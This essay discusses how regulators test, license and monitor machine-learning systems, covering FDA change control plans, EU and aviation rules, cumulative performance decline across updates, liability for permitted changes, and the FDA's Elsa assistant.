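The philosopher Alex John London argues that explanation does not deserve so much effort. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still prescribe lithium without fully understanding why it helps. Plausible theories have also led doctors to harm patients. London concludes that carefully testing a system's accuracy at a particular task matters more than explaining how it works.

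Much of the evidence on attributions and stated reasoning supports London. An explanation can be convincing and false, and officials who trust it may be worse off than those who have only a model's good test record. Regulators already accept good test results without an explanation, since the FDA can approve a drug based on clinical trials even if nobody knows how it works. London's standard seems right for choosing which plants to inspect.

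Refusing a licence differs from prescribing a drug because the applicant cannot decline the refusal and may lose a business as a result. A patient can decline a drug, and her doctor is trying to help her and can stop the treatment if it fails. If the regulator justifies a refusal only by the tool's average accuracy, the applicant has nothing about their own case to dispute.

If the agency refuses a licence, the plant never operates, so nobody learns whether the refusal was a mistake. London's medical examples mostly avoid this practical problem. It is the selective labels problem again, in a worse form, because random visits cannot reveal how a plant that never opened would have performed. Serious reactor accidents are also too rare for any agency to measure how well a model predicts them. London's standard is therefore hardest to meet for the decisions where the applicant has most at stake.

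The agency owes the applicant findings about her plant, which a tool can help officials make, but it does not necessarily owe her an explanation of the model. An attribution such as "Overdue maintenance added 30 points" would be a poor ground for refusal even if it were perfectly accurate. If the rules require timely maintenance and the records show that it is late, the late maintenance is itself the reason for refusal. If the rules do not mention the factor that raised her score, an attribution might help her show that the agency considered something irrelevant. But she would need to confirm it by other means, since attributions can miss factors a model uses or exaggerate their influence.

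### A flag that nobody can explain

The hardest case is an accurate tool that produces an unexplained result. Suppose 200 of an agency's 10,000 plants have a serious hazard. In tests, the tool flags 90% of the hazardous plants and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It then flags a plant with a clean record and complete paperwork. LIME and SHAP rank the inputs' importance differently, and both attribute small amounts of the result to each of dozens of inputs. Changing the inputs one at a time does not remove the flag, and the vendor cannot explain it.

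The regulator may inspect a flagged plant without knowing why the model flagged it. The tool would flag 180 hazardous plants and 980 safe ones, so a flagged plant has about a 16% chance of a serious hazard, compared with 2% for plants in general. An agency may visit plants at random, so it can hardly need an explanation before it visits one with eight times the average risk. US law sets a similar standard. In *Marshall v Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that OSHA needs a warrant if an employer refuses entry, but can get one without specific evidence against that employer if it chose the workplace under a general and neutral plan. A tested ranking model would probably qualify, provided the agency can show what the model predicts and that staff apply it to everyone in the same way.

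If the company asks why the inspectors came, they should say that a model selected the plant and how well the model has performed. They should not present an attribution as the cause of the visit when attribution methods disagree. The inspectors can still use attributions as hints about where to look first, because a bad hint wastes only an hour or two.

The regulator may not revoke the licence on the basis of the flag alone. About 84% of the flagged plants have no serious hazard, so revoking every flagged licence would close 980 safe plants to stop 180 dangerous ones. A better tool would make fewer errors but would not remove the objection. If it caught 99% of the hazardous plants and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, a third of the flagged plants would still be safe, and their owners would have nothing to argue against. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally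 requires an agency to tell a licence holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify revocation, and to give it a chance to comply, before proceedings begin. A score is not a fact about how the plant operates or something its owner did.

The act makes an exception where public health or safety requires otherwise, and an official may worry about waiting if the plant could poison a town. The flag can justify sending more inspectors, with better equipment, the same day. A temporary shutdown needs further evidence, such as a pressure reading outside its limits or a refusal to let the inspectors in, because an official must be able to say what the danger is.

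If the inspectors find a cracked pressure vessel, the shutdown order should be based on the crack, which the owner can have tested, as Chevron did with its stairways. The file should still record that a model prompted the visit, in case someone later challenges how the agency chose the plant.

If inspectors find nothing, the flag becomes much weaker evidence of a hazard. If they detect four out of five serious hazards, 1,016 of the 1,160 flagged plants would pass an inspection, and only 36 of those would have a hazard that the inspectors missed. A plant that passed would then have a risk of about 3.5%, not far above the average. That might justify one further visit by a specialist, but a score that stayed high would not justify returning every month, since repeated inspections would punish the owner for something that nobody can identify and she cannot correct.

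## How to license a product that changes after approval

A regulator that licenses someone else's machine-learning product can refuse approval until the evidence is good enough, which puts it in a stronger position than an inspector who receives an unexplained flag. But the evidence covers the version that the applicant tested, and the applicant may want to change the product a month later. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI, notes that American and European approval both assume a "frozen artifact".

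### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers a specific version of a product for a defined use, based on particular evidence. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorized ContaCT, software that checks scans of the brain's blood vessels for a large blocked artery and alerts a specialist if it suspects one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports that ContaCT caught 87% of blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89% of scans without a blockage (its specificity). Those figures apply only to the version that the manufacturer compared with neuroradiologists' readings.

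If similar software kept learning from the scans at each hospital, soon no hospital would be using the version the manufacturer tested. Copies in different hospitals would also diverge, so no single figure would describe the product's sensitivity.

If the manufacturer instead retrained the model once a year and released a new locked version, each release would still differ from the approved one, but someone could test it before patients depended on it. Most rules on change are written for manufacturers that work this way.

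Drift makes the evidence for a product's approval less reliable, even though the software stays the same. If hospitals buy scanners that produce different-looking images, the sensitivity of software the FDA authorized might fall to 75%. Rules on modifications do not apply, because nobody has modified the software. The certificate stays valid, and only someone who checks the results in use will notice the problem.

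A new use can have the same effect. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) give an example in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). A plant's operator has a camera system that watches for fire in an auxiliary building that has no safety role, and wants to use it in a room full of safety equipment. The model would be the same, but conditions in that room may be unlike anything in its training or tests.

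### The FDA's plans for later changes

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorization before it makes a significant change to a medical device. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The plan says which later changes the manufacturer may make and how it will test each of them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can release any change that follows it without another authorization.

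The FDA accepted some plans before it finished its guidance. One was for Caption Guidance, authorized in 2020, which helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA published detailed recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current edition in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that this edition covers what a plan must contain, how the FDA reviews it, and which changes still need a new application.

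A plan has three parts. Suppose a company wants to retrain its stroke-detection software every year and make it work with a second brand of scanner:

- The description of modifications lists these two changes, the performance the company expects after each, and how often it will make them.
- The modification protocol sets out the method. It covers where the new scans will come from, how the company will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how the company will install it and tell users.
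- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The protocol matters most. The company has to keep its test scans away from the people who train the model, because a model can score well on scans it has learned from. It must set the pass marks beforehand, and if the new version misses them, it must record the failure and withhold the update. The one exception is that the company may test again if it investigates and finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable when a disk has failed halfway through a test, but retests need monitoring because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a worthless update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

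The changes in a plan must also keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA recommends limiting them to a small number of specific changes that the company can test. Retraining on new data would usually qualify. A new source of the same kind of image might also qualify, or better performance for a group of patients the approval already covers. The FDA thinks it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would stay safe if the company changed the conditions the device is meant for.

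The FDA will consider plans that let software keep learning after authorization and install its own changes, and it suggests that manufacturers limit what those changes can do. A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals, provided it states which local conditions justify them. One authorization would then cover many models, and an investigator would need to know which one a particular patient's hospital was using.

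If a company departs from its plan, its device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. An authorized plan therefore has legal force, even though the guidance is not binding.

*Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticizes the FDA's guidance for not specifying how to measure safety and effectiveness over time, and proposes that manufacturers keep showing that their devices stay within set limits on risk. Each plan would need its own limit, because a missed stroke is much worse than a blurred image that someone can retake. Outsiders may not be able to see that limit, since the FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes and tests that leaves out trade secrets.

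*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls these plans the standout innovation in the FDA's system, but considers review before approval stronger than monitoring afterwards. It also cites workforce cuts of about 15%. The concern about monitoring is fair because the FDA does not intend to reassess changes made under a plan, even when the manufacturer later applies for something else. Unless an inspector asks for the records, the agency may never examine an individual update closely.

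Devices built on large language models are even harder to regulate because the manufacturer may not control the changes. For example, another firm may supply the model and later update it. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) asks for comments on this and other problems. The agency describes the document as neither draft nor final guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for such changes range from a note in the manufacturer's own records to authorization before each change, and include change control plans.

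The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval if manufacturers do more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that the FDA's device centre has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years.

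### Substantial modification in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a product needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider (usually the developer) did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects whether the system meets the act's requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts.

For systems that continue to learn, the act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in detail in the technical documentation, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant. This documentation closely resembles an American change control plan, and a manufacturer could probably base both on the same tests.

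An FDA official reviews the American plan and can reject it. In the EU, independent bodies assess many products that were already subject to outside checks, including many medical devices. But for most of the uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, the provider does the assessment. It can write its own list of foreseen changes and judge that list adequate without an official's approval, though an authority can challenge this later.

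These duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives a company a reason to leave an old model unchanged even when retraining would make it safer.

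The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, deals with change more directly. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. An example would be a sensor system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near and keeps adjusting how it recognizes people. The manufacturer must consider from the start how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve, and must set the limits of its safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

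The regulation therefore lets a machine learn within fixed limits. The robot may learn a faster path around a pallet, but it may not leave its defined task and movement space. The regulation also requires a log of new versions of the safety software for five years after each upload, so an investigator should be able to tell which version was running when someone was hurt.

### Aviation and nuclear power

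Aviation authorities have been more reluctant to approve learning in service. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. An airliner must conform to its type design, the approved description of every aircraft of that model. Learned AI fits this practice because a manufacturer that retrains it can submit the new version as a change to the design. With learning AI, two aircraft flying different routes would soon differ from each other and from the approved design.

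The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also limited its 2024 concept paper to models frozen at approval. It issued its first formal proposal in November 2025, in response to the AI Act. Most of its rules do not apply directly to aircraft, but aviation law must take account of the act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements do not include the rule on substantial modification, so aviation will still need its own rules on change. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and the group that helped write it included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

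EASA has since proposed another concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. A manufacturer can train such a model in a simulator and then lock it, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean learning in flight. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second formal proposal, to apply the framework in each area of aviation, would follow in 2026. When EASA (2026) summarized its work for a conference in September, it listed only the first proposal.

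Nuclear regulators have no specific rule for adaptive systems. The three agencies stress that their joint paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that approval by one does not bind the others. The NRC still presents the paper as part of its current international work.

The paper sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system acts on its own. A tool that helps engineers design a safety system could do serious harm, but people have time to check its output. If software controls the plant in real time, nobody may be able to check its output before it takes effect. The agencies conclude that in that case either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must make up for its failures.

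The paper also states that there is no way to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. This is a serious obstacle to changing an approved plant. The NRC has long allowed plant owners to make some changes without its permission, provided that the changes cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction. An owner who cannot estimate how likely a model is to fail will find it hard to show that the next version is only minimally more likely to fail. According to the paper, systems with more autonomy are expected to follow a predetermined change control and notification process, even where failure would do little harm, but the paper does not describe such a process.

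### Operating limits and backup systems

A regulator can make an update less dangerous by setting operating limits, which restrict the conditions in which a system may work and the outputs it may produce. If every permitted output is safe, it matters much less which one the model produces. A camera that finds runways might be approved only for daylight and certain weather, and conventional software would switch it off in other conditions. The nuclear regulators suggest limiting an AI system's inputs and outputs and having conventional systems enforce those limits.

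Where no fixed range is safe, engineers can add a simpler backup that takes over before the system reaches a dangerous state. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes one such design. A complex controller runs the physical process, a monitor watches that process, and a simple controller that engineers have fully verified is ready to take over.

Suppose a machine-learning controller sets the flow of coolant around a chemical tank that must not exceed 100°C. In the worst case the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, and the backup needs five minutes to stop the rise. The backup therefore has to take over by 90°C, or by 88°C if the sensor reading can be a minute old. These figures depend on the tank and the backup, so they stay valid when the owner retrains the model. The regulator can approve them once, and much of the safety argument still holds after every update.

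Even with the backup, an update can make accidents more likely. Suppose the backup fails once in every 10,000 uses. If the old model needed it once a year, the chance of an accident in a year would be 1 in 10,000. If a new version saved energy by running the tank hotter and needed the backup 50 times a year, the chance would be about 1 in 200, even though the new version had broken no rule. The nuclear regulators give a similar warning about an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the turbine broke down more often, there would be more emergency shutdowns of the reactor and needless strain on its protection systems. A plan should therefore limit how often the backup has to act.

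This approach suits machines that have a safe state, such as a closed valve or a stopped robot, but it does little for diagnosis. When stroke software misses a blockage, it reports "no blockage", which is also the right output for most patients. No simple program can reliably detect the mistake, because if one could, the complex program would be unnecessary.

### Monitoring, rollback and the safety case

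For such products, the regulator has to rely on monitoring in the field. This is slow, because someone has to confirm each patient's true diagnosis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 87% to 82%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an analyst would need about 300 patients with confirmed blockages. A hospital that sees 50 a year would need six years, so manufacturers have to pool results from many hospitals, which they cannot do if each hospital has its own version of the product.

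Some products can change faster than their accuracy can be measured. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developers count a prediction as correct if a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. If the company updated the test every month, it could release 30 versions before it had complete outcome data for the first. The test's results could also change what doctors look for and therefore what they find.

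Another difficulty is that the model and the patients can change together. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a paper by FDA researchers, proposes separate measurements of how much an update improves performance on current data, how much a change in the data has shifted performance, and how much of its earlier ability the model keeps. Suppose a model scored 90% on last year's patients but would score only 84% on this year's, who are harder cases. An update that scores 88% this year is a four-point improvement, even though its score is lower than last year's.

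When monitoring reveals a problem, the quickest response is often rollback, or returning to an earlier version. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for clinical software, includes a registry that records every change and allows rollback to earlier releases. Rollback requires a saved copy, which a continuously learning system may not have. The old version may also have become unsafe, perhaps because the hospital has replaced its scanners. A plan should therefore specify which version is the fallback and how often the manufacturer will test it on current data.

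A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear sites must have one. For the chemical tank, the main claim might be that the temperature will not exceed 100°C. That would rest on further claims about the sensor, the backup and how often the model has to be overridden. When the owner retrains the model, the evidence about the sensor and the backup still applies, but the evidence about overrides is out of date. An updated safety case would identify the affected claim, add new test results and give the number of the release they apply to. If the owner changes only the version number on the front page, the safety case will describe a system that the plant no longer uses.

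### How small losses add up

A plan also has to specify what the company must compare each new version with. No test can prove that two models are exactly equal, so regulators usually allow a margin. Suppose sensitivity starts at *s*₀ and each version may be up to *m* points worse than the last. After *n* updates, the rule guarantees only that

*s*ₙ ≥ *s*₀ − *n* × *m*.

Suppose the software's sensitivity starts at 95%, and an update passes if its sensitivity is no more than 2 points below the previous version's. Ten approved updates could then lower sensitivity to 75%, so that the software would miss 250 of every 1,000 patients with the disease instead of 50. If the company compares each update with the original version instead, sensitivity stays at 93% or higher however many updates follow, apart from measurement error.

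Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, where companies test a new drug against the last one shown to be not much worse than its predecessor. Feng and colleagues show that a stricter rule can fail in the same way. In their simulations, a new version must improve either sensitivity or specificity and lower the other by no more than 5 points. They imagined a developer whose updates alternate between improving one measure and improving the other, each time gaining 1.25 points on one and losing 2.5 on the other. After two updates, both measures are 1.25 points lower.

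They then compared six approval policies in several situations, running each simulation 50 times. The table gives the average final sensitivity in per cent.

| Policy | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve, then fall and rise in turn | Same model retrained on more data | Every update much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow no updates | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1 | 95.8 | 80.3 |
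| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 95.6 | 80.2 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 95.8 | 80.3 |
| Compare with all approved versions, limiting the number of bad approvals | 77.8 | 79.9 | 95.2 | 80.1 |
| Compare with all approved versions, limiting bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 77.7 | 79.9 | 95.4 | 80.2 |

When updates slowly got worse, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% if each update was compared with the last version. Comparing each update with the original version prevented nearly all of that fall. But this test did poorly when updates first improved and then went up and down in quality, because a product that has become much better than its original version can lose most of its gains and still pass.

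The last two policies avoid both problems by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. They also limit errors across the whole series of tests, because a company that tests often enough would otherwise eventually get a bad update through by luck. Each test uses up part of an error allowance, and the company recovers that part only after a set time. Under the last policy, the company can also increase its allowance by proving that a version is better than the previous benchmark. Approval alone does not increase the allowance, because a company could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

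This protection delays good updates, so patients would use inferior versions for longer. When every update was much better, average sensitivity over the whole period was 79.0% if the regulator approved them all and 75.3% under the stricter of the two policies.

The FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the original and the last modified version. This is better than either comparison alone, but a product can still lose all its gains through a series of small declines. Suppose sensitivity starts at 80% and rises to 92% over several updates. If both comparisons allow a drop of 2 points, later updates could lower sensitivity to 90%, then 88%, and so on down to 78%, and every update would pass. A plan can prevent this by also requiring comparison with the best earlier version.

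None of these policies is safe if conditions change enough to alter which model is better. In one simulation, each proposed update was worse on average but looked better at certain times. The policy that limited the number of bad approvals then averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original model. Feng and her colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and let the automatic policy handle the updates in between, which seems a sensible condition for any long-running plan.

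### Whether advance approval hands over the decision

An obvious objection to all these plans is that the developer makes the decisions. The company proposes the change, trains the model, runs the test, judges whether it has followed the plan and releases the update, and the regulator may see none of this. Companies also have reasons to change a product that are unrelated to patients. Feng and colleagues mention that frequent changes make it harder for competitors to compare their products with the original, and that "new and improved" versions sell well.

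The usual reply is that the regulator decides the rule and the company only applies it. This reply is strong in American law. Congress expressly allowed the FDA to approve these plans, so the limits on delegating decisions to outside bodies are unlikely to block them.

The regulator decides which updates are allowed only if its rule for them is precise. Suppose a plan allows the company to retrain its stroke software "whenever this improves performance". The company would choose the measure, the patients and the size of the improvement, so it would be making the decision. Suppose instead that the plan allows retraining once a year on scans from two named brands of scanner, and that the company may release the result only if sensitivity is at least 86% and specificity at least 88% on 1,000 new scans held by an outside laboratory. Two engineers who had the plan and the results would agree on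 whether the update was allowed. The regulator would then have made the decision itself, and it could give reasons for both thresholds.

Even a precise plan leaves some discretion to the company, which can train fifty candidate updates and submit the one that happens to suit the test. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers companies that choose among candidates by having a language model grade the results. It notes that the FDA has not said what evidence an update chosen this way needs, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation under the plan. Research on these AI judges is new, and 19 of the paper's 66 references are preprints. The proposal is still reasonable, because without it the evidence for an update would come partly from the model that selected it.

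Approving each update separately doesn't guarantee that the regulator stays in control either. Even a careful reviewer who compares each version only with the last one can approve a series of small losses that add up to a large one. A plan with a fixed minimum would prevent this. American law already applies this idea to competing products, most of which reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan. However, once the FDA clears a changed version in a later application, that version can become the new standard of comparison.

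Advance approval can be accountable if the plan is specific, someone other than the developer controls the test data, and the regulator sees the results of each update. The regulator should also keep the power to suspend the plan when new evidence appears, so that it isn't bound by a judgement it made before the first update existed.

### Who answers for a permitted change that causes harm

Suppose the company follows its plan exactly, but the new version misses strokes in patients with an unusual arrangement of arteries, and three of them die. The approved test included too few scans of such patients to reveal the problem.

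The company has to answer for the update, because the plan permitted the change without requiring it and the company chose to release it. The official who approved the plan also has to answer for the test it contained. A forum can ask her why 1,000 scans seemed enough, whether anyone asked about unusual patients, and why the plan did not require results for each group. She cannot excuse herself by saying she never saw the update, because when she approved the plan she was deciding how to handle updates she would not see.

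Accountability shifts if someone broke the plan. If the company skipped a test, it is mainly accountable, although the regulator may have to explain why no inspector noticed. If the hospital ignored a notice that the new version did not work with its old scanner, the hospital is accountable too. In the EU, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that retrained the software on its own patients' data could therefore become responsible for it without realizing.

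American law might leave a gap in compensation. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most thorough form of approval blocks many state-law claims that the approved device was unsafe. If courts applied this to a change made under an approved plan, the families could lose much of their case against the company. Their claims against the FDA might also fail, because the immunity that defeated the claims over the Varig fire would probably cover a decision about how much testing to demand. Most devices, however, reach the market through the comparison with an existing product, and in *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996) the court allowed claims about such a device to proceed.

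Immunity also ends where a binding rule leaves the agency no choice. In *Berkovitz v United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine that the government had licensed and released. The Supreme Court let the family sue over claims that officials had broken mandatory rules on testing. A regulator that bound itself to check every update, and then failed to do so, could face a similar claim, which gives agencies an incentive to keep their own duties vague.

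The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such a gap less likely. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if an update under its control caused it. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. Approval of a plan would not by itself excuse the manufacturer.

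When patients die after a product has changed, someone has to establish which version was used to examine them, which test that version had passed and who had approved the test. Without a saved copy of that version, the families may be unable to prove that the change caused the deaths. A regulator should therefore approve a plan for continued learning only if it requires a copy of every version used on patients to be kept.

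## Testing and updating the regulator's own tools

A manufacturer that retrains its stroke software under a change plan has to show that the new version passed tests the FDA accepted beforehand. No outside body has to accept the tests when the FDA updates the software its own reviewers use, so the office that wants the tool may also be the one that approves it.

### The FDA's Elsa

On 2 June 2025, nearly a month early, the FDA launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, for all its staff (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*). The agency said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical protocols (trial plans) and to identify high-priority inspection targets. It called the pilot "very successful" but gave no results.

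Version 4.0 followed on 6 May 2026, together with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and other data. According to the FDA (2026), staff can now query this data through Elsa without uploading documents for each conversation. They can also use Elsa to draft documents, analyse numbers and build agents for particular jobs.

The link to HALO makes answers harder to check. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a reviewer said that the early Elsa had no access to agency files. A reviewer who uploaded a test report could compare the answer with that report. Now the software selects the documents, and the reviewer may not know which relevant ones it missed. Athni (2026) warns in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that a retrieval error can now spread through a whole review. Custom agents add to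 the problem because each has its own instructions, so tests of Elsa itself would not show whether an office's newly built agent works.

The best-known evidence on Elsa's accuracy comes from FDA employees who spoke to CNN in July 2025. Three said it had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. Gizmodo reported that staff had also asked it basic questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class the FDA had approved for children, and received confident but wrong answers. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

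RAPS's *FDA* reported that only a month earlier, officials had told a conference that Elsa could not hallucinate if staff used it on document libraries. That claim was too strong, because a model can still misstate what is in a document library. The invented studies would not contradict it, though, if they came from questions asked without documents.

Some staff had better experiences. One reviewer told RAPS (2025) that they had used Elsa to compare test reports with international standards and then confirmed its answers. None of these accounts provides an error rate. The critics may have remembered the worst failures, the satisfied reviewer described only their own checks, and all of them used a version the agency has since replaced.

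The FDA now says its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". This can't be literally true, because nobody can verify the process by which a large language model reaches an answer. The claim is plausible if the agency means that reviewers check important answers before using them. But the agency is its only source, and does not seem to have published how often reviewers check or how many errors they catch.

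Officials gave more detail at a 2026 conference on food and drug law, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden. They described REN Bench, an automated system that checks language models' outputs against the FDA's own datasets, and a way to connect models to data while keeping an audit trail. Both are sensible, but outsiders cannot judge REN Bench without its questions and scores. The officials also reported 98% accuracy for software that redacts confidential information from documents before release. If this means the software misses 2% of confidential passages, a release with 500 such passages would expose ten.

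Steven Musser, a senior food official, acknowledged that these tools' answers can vary from one query to the next. A tool might also report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without considering which studies were better. Officials also acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about promotional material, although the FDA had said publicly that it did not use AI for enforcement. In another pilot, the agency uses AI to select low-risk facilities for one-day inspections. A mistake could mean that a plant needing a full inspection gets only a brief visit.

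There seems to be no independent evaluation of Elsa, and several people who could have answered for it have left the FDA. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the commissioner who launched Elsa, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had gone. Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulatory strategy, said it was unclear who now led and governed the agency's AI work. Congress can still question the FDA, but current officials would have to defend a choice they may not have made.

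### A new model for political reasons

The largest known change to Elsa was a switch of its primary model for reasons unrelated to accuracy. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the model behind Elsa, after its developer, Anthropic, and the Pentagon disagreed over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Clinical Leader (2026). The following Monday, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), cut off its employees' direct access to Claude. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* reported that a banner on an internal FDA website announced that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's primary model.

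Both models remained available in Elsa at first, and the president had allowed six months for the change. But an FDA employee told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", because reviewers had spent a year learning to write prompts for the old model. So even an equally capable new model can lower the quality of reviews until staff learn where it goes wrong.

In *Elsa's AI Model Migration*, Chew and Yang (2026) explain that the developers had also tuned the rest of Elsa to Claude, including its document search and standard prompts. They argue that changing the model therefore requires retesting the whole system, but found little public information on the test plans or the criteria for accepting the result. The hosting seems to have changed too. Axios reported that the FDA had built Elsa in Amazon's government cloud, whereas version 4.0 runs in Google's.

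Chew and Yang, who advise companies on AI and FDA rules, also warn that reviewers might examine part of an application with one model and part with the other. The record could then contain conflicting analyses, which a company could use to challenge the decision in court. This is a prediction, not a report of an actual case. The FDA could reduce the risk by recording which version each reviewer used. Gemini may well be the better model for this work, but applicants can't know that without published tests.

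### What the American and Canadian rules require

The main American rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued on 3 April 2025, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025). Mondaq notes that it covers both independent regulatory agencies and executive departments, so it should apply to the NRC as well as the FDA and the FAA. It was still in force on 27 August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management applied it to federal hiring, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*.

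The strictest requirements apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*, an agency must test such a tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor its performance and train its users. The agency must also give affected people timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

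Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the tool, according to FedScoop. They can also grant themselves a waiver, which Brookings says they must disclose. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including those in critical infrastructure and medical devices, but an agency can decide that a particular use does not meet the definition.

HHS marked only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. Neither is at the FDA, so HHS does not treat Elsa as high-impact. It also decided that 13 other uses were not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that they are. The Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, marked 59% of its uses as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be using the words "a principal basis" to get around the rules. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

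OPM's August memo shows how those words might apply to a regulator's reviewers, though it concerns hiring and so does not settle how the FDA should classify its tools. OPM says an AI summary of a candidate is not a principal basis for a decision if the official independently reviews the underlying record. If the official approves the summary without that review, it is a principal basis and the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

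By this reasoning, the strict rules would apply to Elsa only in offices where reviewers rely on its summary instead of reading the application themselves. An agency can find out whether they do so only by studying how they work. If it assumes that reviewers check everything, it exempts the tool from testing without evidence that they do. However, OPM also said that agencies must regularly validate tools that are not high-impact, according to Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026).

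Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a wider scope. It covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it, so it still applies when a person signs the decision. Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decisions it affects, and publish the results. The score determines which of four impact levels the system falls into. At least one qualified expert must review a system at the second level or above, rising to two experts at the highest level, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

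The directive covers administrative decisions about clients, including businesses. It would probably apply if the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission used a tool to assess whether an application met its requirements. It is less clear whether the directive would cover a tool that only finds documents, and it probably would not cover one that helps staff write general regulations.

The Canadian rules are better suited to a safety regulator's review tools because they start from what the tool does rather than how carefully officials say they check it. They are still a form of self-regulation, since the department answers its own questionnaire and can choose its reviewer, who may come from another part of government. The directive also sets no maximum error rate. But under these rules, a tool like Elsa would have had a published assessment and, if it scored above the lowest level, a published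 expert review.

### Updating a tool step by step

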